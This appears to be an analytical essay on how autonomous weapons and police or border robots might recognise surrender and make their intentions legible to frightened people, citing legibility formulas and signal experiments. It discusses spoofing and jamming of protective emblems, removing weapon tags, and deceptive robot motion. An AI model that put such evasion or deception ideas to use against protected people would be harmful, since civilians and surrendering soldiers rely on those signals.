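Engineers and commanders choose how certain an autonomous weapon must be that someone is surrendering before it holds fire, and the people at risk have no say. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a style of military command in which leaders set the acceptable risk and subordinates decide how to carry out the mission. With an autonomous weapon, someone has to turn that acceptable risk into a numerical threshold in the software before launch. Armies may be tempted to set the threshold too high, because soldiers will complain about fighters who escaped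 after a false sign of surrender, but people killed while trying to surrender cannot report the mistake.

Sparrow offers three possible standards for a machine: matching what soldiers actually achieve, matching what a soldier who makes every reasonable effort would achieve, or coming close to perfection. The lowest standard would still save lives if soldiers' record is poor enough. But surrendering people are entitled to a reasonable effort, and that should hold whether an army sends soldiers or a machine.

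No single accuracy figure can show that a weapon meets any of these standards everywhere. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that reliability depends on the context and the user. A system that passes tests in an open field by day may fail in a smoky street.

### Emblems and beacons

Some proposals would give the machine a signal designed for its sensors, so that it would not have to interpret gestures. Existing emblems were designed for human eyes. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) note in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* that darkness or dust can hide a red cross, and that its colour may not stand out on an infrared camera.

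Hinck and colleagues suggest that hospitals could transmit a protective radar signal. An approaching weapon would locate the source, check it against a database of protected sites and send a radio query to an electronic tag there. If the tag responded, the weapon would break off its attack.

Patients would not need to carry anything, know about the system or trust it, but they would depend on every army fitting the receivers and leaving them switched on. Devitt and colleagues point out that American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 even though it had reported its location and was on a no-strike list. An automatic check might have prevented that mistake, but it would not stop an operator who attacks ambulances deliberately, as some have in Kherson.

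An army could fake the emblem by putting a transmitter on an ammunition store, or jam the signal from a real one. Digital certificates, like those that verify websites' identities, would make the emblem harder to copy, and the ICRC could cancel the certificates of anyone who misused them. Misuse would still be hard to expose, because nobody can photograph a radio signal and a drone that turned away might never report why.

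For people on the move, Hinck and colleagues propose tagging weapons instead, so that a machine would treat anyone without a tagged weapon as protected. This is the best of the electronic ideas for civilians, because it requires nothing from them. A soldier could also make his surrender easier to detect by dropping his rifle and walking away from it.

It is also the easiest to cheat, because a fighter could remove the tag and the machine would then treat him as a civilian. Every manufacturer would have to fit tags, and somebody would have to add them to all the hand-held weapons already in use. Soldiers would be unlikely to welcome a tag that helps enemy drones find them.

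A surrender beacon, which a soldier would switch on to give up, would avoid some of these problems. Sparrow thinks beacons are plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, less plausible for every infantryman, and wildly implausible for militias. Civilians probably wouldn't have them either. Machines would still need to recognise gestures unless they could lawfully ignore every other way of surrendering, which would be disastrous for anyone whose beacon was lost or broken.

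Even people who had a beacon might fear that it would give away their position, as the migrants in Nogales feared the phone tool for finding water would. A soldier's own side might detect his beacon and shoot him. Certificates can show that a beacon is genuine, but not that the person who switched it on means to give up, so they cannot prevent feigned surrender.

### Holding fire when unsure

A rule to hold fire when unsure would protect civilians who own no device and have never heard of the rule. Musandu (2014) outlined an early version in which a weapon keeps tracking a person who obeys a demand to surrender, but the weapon does not attack them. If the weapon's rules give conflicting results, it cancels the action and waits for another reading.

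This helps when the software can detect a reason for doubt, such as two sensors that disagree, but not when it is wrong and detects no conflict. In Salih and colleagues' tests, once the operator stood more than about two metres away, the face detector began detecting faces in the background. The separate identity check rejected them, but the part of the software that chose the drone's next action still received a report that a face was present.

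Wood describes a version of the rule that depends less on the software's confidence. When fighters wear no uniform, soldiers often have to hold fire until a person does something violent, and machines could do the same. The engineer John Canning, whom Sparrow discusses, suggested letting machines attack only targets that are firing, or only weapons rather than the people holding them.

Enemy soldiers could exploit such a rule by hiding their weapons and holding their fire while a drone was nearby. Sparrow thinks this would prevent an army from making many useful attacks, although he accepts that a drone has military value if its presence alone stops enemy fire. Aiming only at weapons would still endanger the people beside them. A machine can also misidentify weapons. Wood imagines a drone that mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

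The right amount of restraint also depends on the weapon. Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that whether someone is out of the fight depends partly on the relative power of the two sides. A wounded man with a pistol may endanger a soldier entering his trench but pose almost no threat to an armed drone high above him.

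A machine could also refer doubtful cases to a person. ICRAC (2018), a campaign group of robotics and arms-control experts, proposed that systems should delay an attack to allow a human decision where there is time for one. Sparrow objects that this fails when the radio link is down, and the need to operate without a link is one of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons. In that case, the rule protects people only if the weapon breaks off the attack. The rule also fails if the software refers only the cases it classifies as uncertain, because a person would then never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

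People on the ground cannot tell whether a particular drone follows the rule, so they have little reason to trust it. A family in Kherson that hides from every drone would be sensible to keep hiding. The rule would help them only if the drone found them.

### Keeping people off the target list

ICRAC goes further and says that machines should never select human targets on their own. The ICRC, as quoted by Trabucco and Heller, also says that using autonomous weapons against people "should be ruled out". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous systems that target people even when a human retains control. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) points out that attackers using any such system would have to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected.

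This position has a practical advantage over beacons and better cameras because people do not have to prove anything to a machine that cannot attack them, and nobody has to decide how many missed surrenders are acceptable.

Trabucco and Heller object that if machines ever obey the law of war better than soldiers do, banning them would mean preferring more deaths to fewer. They also doubt that the countries investing most in these weapons would join a ban. But they acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared how well machines and soldiers comply. Until somebody does, their objection justifies doing that research, but not letting machines select people as targets.

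A ban on targeting people would also have to deal with vehicles. Software that attacks only trucks can still kill a driver who has stopped to surrender, or a family fleeing in a similar truck. In Kherson, where Russian operators often attack cars, a ban that covered only people on foot would leave many residents exposed.

Hepworth and colleagues report that UN talks have moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither phrase settles whether a machine may select a person as its target. States had still not agreed on any of this after the Geneva talks in November 2026.

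## How can a machine show people what it is about to do?

Even if software recognised every raised hand, people would still have to guess what the machine was going to do. Roboticists have studied how robots can signal their intentions, mainly with robots that clear tables or share a corridor with pedestrians. They have a formal measure of legibility and, as of 2026, several experiments that compare speech, text, lights and movement. None of those experiments involved an armed machine or a real police incident.

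### A measure of legibility

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) began the formal account of how a robot's motion can show its goal. In this account, an observer sees part of the robot's path and infers where the robot is going. A path is legible if its early part makes the true goal seem probable to the observer.

To calculate that probability, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A goal then becomes less likely the more of a detour the robot has made on the way to it:

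$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(-C(\xi_{S\to Q}) - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\; P(G)$$

Here $S$ is the starting point, $Q$ is the robot's current position and $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path between them. $G$ is one of the possible goals. $C$ is the cost of the path so far, for example its length, and $V_G(Q)$ and $V_G(S)$ are the lowest possible costs of reaching $G$ from $Q$ and from $S$. $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought $G$ was before the robot moved. $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

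The legibility of a whole path is a weighted average of the probability of the true goal, here in the form that Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) use in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G_R \mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

$G_R$ is the robot's real goal, $\xi(t)$ is its position at time $t$, and $T$ is the duration of the movement. The weight $T-t$ falls from $T$ at the start to zero at the end, so a path scores well if observers guess the goal correctly early on.

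Predictable motion, by contrast, follows the path that someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference to that between the habitual scrawl people use in their diaries and the clearer handwriting they use for somebody else. A robot hand that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects is predictable. If it curves away from the other object, it is less predictable but shows sooner which one it will pick up.

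Suppose a drone is flying along a street towards a person 40 metres ahead. It will either stop beside the person or fly on to a point 40 metres further along, and the person considers both equally likely. If efficiency is measured by distance in metres, a straight path is the most efficient route to both goals, so the person cannot tell from it which goal the drone has until the drone reaches them. Now suppose the drone swings steadily out to the side, reaches ten metres from the centre of the street at the halfway mark, and then flies parallel to the street.

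| Distance covered along the street | Chance that the drone will pass, if it flies straight | Chance that it will pass, if it swings out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 50% | 56% |
| 20 metres | 50% | 82% |
| 30 metres | 50% | 96% |

At the 20-metre mark, the drone that swings out would travel 4.72 metres farther than the direct route if it stopped beside the person, but only 3.19 metres farther if it passed. This difference of 1.53 metres makes passing about 4.6 ($e^{1.53}$) times as likely as stopping. If the three moments in the table have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the path that swings out scores 0.71 and the straight path scores 0.50.

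Showing that a drone is going to stop is harder. Any detour before it reaches the person lengthens the route to the stopping point at least as much as the route past it, so in this example no path can raise the probability of stopping above 50% before the drone gets there. To signal a stop earlier, the operator would need a light, a voice or a change of speed.

In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggerated movement helps only up to a point, beyond which people become confused and less sure what the robot is doing. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that early methods also assumed an observer who could see everything. A real person watches from one place and can see a drone move sideways much more easily than they can judge how fast it is approaching. Some movements may not be meant for the person below.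 In *Swarm sign language* (2026), Rey, Moras and colleagues have drones signal to each other without radio by flying shapes such as squares, circles and spirals.

### Words, lights and body movement

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of signals in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* They showed 210 people short videos of Spot, the model of robot dog that police sent into the house in Barnstable. Each participant watched ten clips of the robot turning, setting off, or meeting a pedestrian, chose what it would do next from six options, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

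| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | About 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | About 58% | Not significantly different from no signal |
| Speech | About 82% | Above 5.5 |
| Text on the robot | About 88% | Above 5.5 |

Without a signal, participants did no better than chance. Body movement tripled their accuracy but made them slightly less confident. When the researchers combined signals that agreed, confidence rose to about 6.1, but accuracy was no better than with speech or text alone. A machine that flashes, talks and gestures at once could therefore make people more confident in their interpretation without making it more accurate.

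The test favoured signals that used words. The robot's display read "TURNING LEFT" and one of the possible answers was "Turn Left", so participants only had to read it. The researchers had also enlarged the display in the videos. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online videos may overstate how well such signals work, and that noise, viewing angle and language would matter on a street.

In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared how well people understood a robot's messages on video and in person. They showed videos of a wheeled robot to 97 people online, then repeated the test in person with 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich, where an experimenter steered the robot by remote control. The robot communicated through either a strip of lights or a small humanoid figure on top that spoke, pointed and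 turned its head. The online participants interpreted 65% of the messages correctly, compared with 35% for the museum visitors.

People understood the speaking figure better than the lights. Across both settings, 77% understood from the figure that the robot was about to turn, compared with 33% of those who saw a yellow light sweep along the strip. For a request for attention, 85% understood the figure and 39% understood the lights. The gap was smallest for a fault in the robot, at 91% and 77%, because the lights pulsed red and people learn early in life that red means something is wrong.

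The robot also pulsed red when something blocked its path. About 77% of people took that to mean an error. The researchers counted this as correct, but people who understood only that would not have known to move the obstacle. Lights can work as reminders of a convention people already know, but they are poor at conveying anything specific. The museum visitors knew they were judging a robot's messages and were probably more interested in technology than most people.

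### Pedestrians who are busy

People walking towards a robot need to know how it will pass them, more than where it will end up. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a mock hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. Software steered the robot with five strategies in turn. One made its destination obvious, one signalled a passing side chosen at random, two adapted the side to the person's movement, and one only avoided collisions.

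The researchers measured how many seconds before their closest point the person and the robot were on course to pass each other at a comfortable distance. This was 1.63 and 1.16 seconds with the adaptive strategies, 1.22 seconds with the random-side strategy, and 0.28 seconds when the robot only avoided collisions. It was 0.08 seconds when the robot signalled its destination, and participants rated this robot the least competent. They could already see that it was heading for the other end of the hallway, so they learned nothing useful from the signal.

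Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive strategies still settled the encounter earlier than plain collision avoidance did (2.35 and 1.78 seconds, compared with 0.81). But these participants, unlike the earlier group, did not rate the robots differently, so movement may guide people even when they hardly notice it. The adaptive robots also did more of the collision avoidance themselves. Part of the benefit may therefore come from their getting out of the way, which Goyal and colleagues accept is hard to separate from the effect of showing people what the robot will do.

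Drones can also carry displays. In *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads*, Zhang, Wang and Hoggenmüller (2026) put 18 people aged 20 to 34 in a virtual-reality simulation of a busy four-lane road. One drone projected a green crossing and a countdown onto the road, with red lines to warn of traffic. Another carried a screen with messages such as "safe to cross". Participants felt safer and reported less mental effort with either drone than with none, but their trust did not differ significantly.

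Participants pressed a button when they would have crossed, so the results measure how safe they felt, not whether a car would have hit them. One participant said that with the drones they "did not need to look left and right", which would be dangerous if a drone made a mistake. Three others worried that a drone so close could injure them.

### From a museum to a war

The people in these experiments were safe, most had heard in advance what the study was about, and they had no reason to think the robot would lie to them. Their failures to understand the robot are therefore better evidence about armed and police machines than their successes. If calm museum visitors misread two messages in three, frightened people are unlikely to do better with the same signals. A high score for speech shows only that speech can work when people are listening and believe what they hear.

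Disbelief is the hardest problem to solve with better movement. In the drone example, the person began by thinking that passing and stopping were equally likely. Suppose instead that someone in Kherson is 95% sure the drone is coming for them. The same wide swing raises their estimate of the chance of a pass to only 20% at the 20-metre mark. Their estimate reaches 55% at the 30-metre mark, but by then the drone is 14 metres away, and they should have run long before.

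A frightened person may not look at the machine at all. Goyal and colleagues allow for inattention by dividing the costs in the formula by a number, $\lambda$, that is higher for a more distracted person. With $\lambda$ at 5, the 82% in the table falls to 58%. The distraction tested was answering questions about a recording, which is mild compared with running for a cellar. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ in people who think they are about to die.

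Text was the best signal in the Spot videos, but it is nearly useless at a distance. A person with normal eyesight can just make out letters 15 centimetres tall at 100 metres. A ten-letter word that size would be well over a metre wide, too big for most quadcopters to carry. A loudspeaker reaches further, but it only helps people who know the language and can hear it over the propellers.

People can also read the same machine differently in different places. In *Robots in the City* (2026), people compared photographs of streets with and without robots. One man in his twenties said a robot made a dark street feel safer, but that by day "the robot felt like a threat instead". People in Antonivka would presumably also judge the place as much as the machine, so a friendly voice or a rounded shape would do little to reassure them.

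People who understand a robot's order may still not obey it. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and describes the findings on robots with authority as mixed. In one experiment, people were less likely to go along with a punishment when a robot administered it. A police robot is by definition in charge, and *A Matter of Height* (2025) cites an experiment in which people followed requests less willingly from a robot in charge than from one in the role of a peer.

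### What a machine should do

The experiments still support some requirements for any machine that has to deal with people who may be afraid of it.

A machine should show who controls it. Painted police markings can be hard to see from the ground, as they were at the staged bank robbery in Switzerland. The operator could also name the police force over a loudspeaker, and the drone could broadcast a case number for people to look up on a phone. Either message could be false, but a resident could check the case number with the police.

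A machine that is only watching should look or sound different from one whose operator is about to act. The museum robot's red light is a small example of the problem with giving one signal two meanings. Movement is a bad way to show the difference, because people interpret it based on their experience. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a drone could hover to show that it is monitoring traffic and approach to show that someone can cross, but people in Kherson have learned to hide from a drone that does either. A machine should warn people with words or with a sound it uses for nothing else.

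A machine should acknowledge a person's signal. In the hallway study, participants rated the robots that responded to their movement about 5.7 out of 9 for competence, compared with 5.05 for the robot that stuck to its chosen side. Ukraine's quadcopters acknowledge surrendering soldiers by moving up and down. A reply also limits the harm from recognition errors, because someone who gets no reply knows to try again.

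A machine's reply should make clear whom it is for. Salih and colleagues note that a camera-based gesture recogniser responds to whichever hand comes into view. In a crowd, the wrong person may think the machine has answered them. Their drone responds only to its authorised operator, but a machine that looks for signs of surrender has to accept them from strangers.

People also need time to comply. The museum robot used 20 words to ask for help with an obstacle, which take about eight seconds to say at an ordinary pace. An FPV drone can fly more than 200 metres in that time. The distracted people in the hallway walked 14% more slowly than the others and reported about twice the mental demand. An operator should therefore start counting the time people have to comply when the message ends, and should allow for people who are slow because they are injured, old or carrying a child.

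Each message should contain one simple instruction. Spot's phrases were two words long, and adding lights or movement did not improve accuracy. People can still be unsure whom a short phrase is for, as happened in the firefighting trial, so "Man in the red coat, stop" is better than "stop". The operator should repeat the instruction in every language people nearby are likely to speak.

Finally, people need a way to reach a human. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) is a field study of an urban robot that showed passers-by when it was uncertain and let them help it. Ten participants said this made them trust the robot more, and six said it made no difference. Being able to intervene eased some people's worries about machines taking over. Someone facing a police robot needs to communicate more urgently than these passers-by, whom the robot did not threaten. A two-way speaker would let that person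 tell a human that they are deaf in one ear, cannot walk or have not understood.

### Concealment, copying and threats

Armed forces have reason to object to this, because they gain from concealment. A pilot who announced an attack would give fighters time to shoot the drone down or escape. Yammanuru and colleagues offer a partial answer with a planner that makes a robot's goal clear to trusted observers and hides it from hostile ones. The planner scores each observer from -1 for hostile to 1 for trusted, and accounts for which part of the route each can see. The robot can then avoid a hostile observer's field of view, or head for a decoy goal while that observer is watching.

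The planner has worked in simulated examples, but it would fail on a street in a front-line town. A soldier and a shopkeeper on the same corner see the same drone, so any path that reassures the shopkeeper by showing what the drone is about to do also shows the soldier.

Concealment helps only with some tasks. A drone that leads a prisoner across a field or brings water to a wounded man fails if the person misunderstands it, and so does an evacuation order. The law of war also limits secrecy, since Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. That exception is wide enough to cover most FPV strikes, so it would be unrealistic to expect a drone that is already attacking a lawful target to signal much about what it will do next.

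Another objection is that an attacker can copy any signal that people trust. A planner that makes a robot's movements legible can maximise the probability observers assign to a false goal as easily as to the true one. In *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa asked six novices and a professional animator to draw paths that would mislead an observer. In 67% of the novices' paths for the main scenarios, the robot exaggerated its movement towards the wrong goal. When robots moved this way, observers confidently inferred the wrong goal.

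Some participants did not believe a robot could deceive them on purpose and found innocent explanations for its behavior. Those who did see intent tended to trust the robot less, and the most effective trick stopped working when the robot had to deceive people repeatedly. Something similar seems to have happened in Nuseirat, where people learned to ignore real cries after reports of recorded ones. An army that fakes a rescue signal may catch a few people, but it also makes the signal useless to its own rescuers.

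People can't check a drone's digital signature by looking at it, but police can let them confirm a case number through the emergency line. In a war, the safest signals are ones an attacker couldn't fake without giving something up. A drone that backs off 100 metres after a person raises their hands loses some of its advantage, whereas it loses none by playing a recording that says "you are safe". The drone could still come back, so the person would be wise to use the time to reach cover.

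The most serious objection is that a clearer machine may only threaten people more effectively. Legibility measures how quickly people infer a goal, whether or not the goal is acceptable, so a drone that dives straight at someone can score very well. Clearer orders could also help an army empty a neighbourhood, and a show of fear by the machine might help too. *A Matter of Height* cites an experiment in which people left earlier and faster when the robot asking them to evacuate seemed nervous and afraid.

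A clear threat is still better than an unclear one if people who obey it are then safe. People who stayed out of Kherson's mapped red zones had no guarantee of safety. This is a reason to judge a machine by what happened to the people it addressed, including those who could not obey, rather than by how many obeyed. The requirements to acknowledge signals, allow time and provide a human contact also restrict the operator, because an operator who has to answer a person's questions before acting cannot use the machine only to frighten them.

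### Police, borders and combat

Police can meet nearly all of these requirements, because they usually want the person to understand and only the robot is at immediate risk. The main exception is covert surveillance, where an announcement would defeat the purpose and a court or an elected body has to limit its use.

| Requirement | Police and border machines | Combat machines |
|---|---|---|
| Show who controls the machine | Yes, except during authorised covert surveillance | For rescue, evacuation and surrender; rarely during an attack |
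| Separate watching from warning | Yes | Only where an army wants people to act on the warning |
| Acknowledge a person's signal | Yes; at the border, mainly requests for help | Yes, if the machine can hover or wait |
| Allow time to comply | Yes, unless someone's life is in immediate danger | Yes for quadcopters and ground robots; seldom possible for an FPV drone |
| Give one simple instruction | Yes | Yes, whenever the machine gives orders |
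| Offer a way to reach a human | Yes | Where a microphone and the radio link allow it |

If a border tower flashed a light whenever it detected someone, a healthy group would probably retreat into rougher country, and the longer route could kill them. But the two Guatemalan cousins who waved at every drone badly needed to know whether anybody had seen them. A tower or drone could stay dark when it detects people and signal only to those who ask for help, for instance by waving or lighting a fire. The signal should include how long help will take, so that people can decide whether to stay where they are. It should also include who is coming, even though some migrants will then leave to avoid the Border Patrol.

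In combat, the choice of machine matters more than the design of its signals, because a better signal light on an FPV drone would not help anyone in the drone's last seconds of flight. Where commanders expect civilians or surrendering soldiers, they would have to send a machine that can wait before sending something like an FPV drone.
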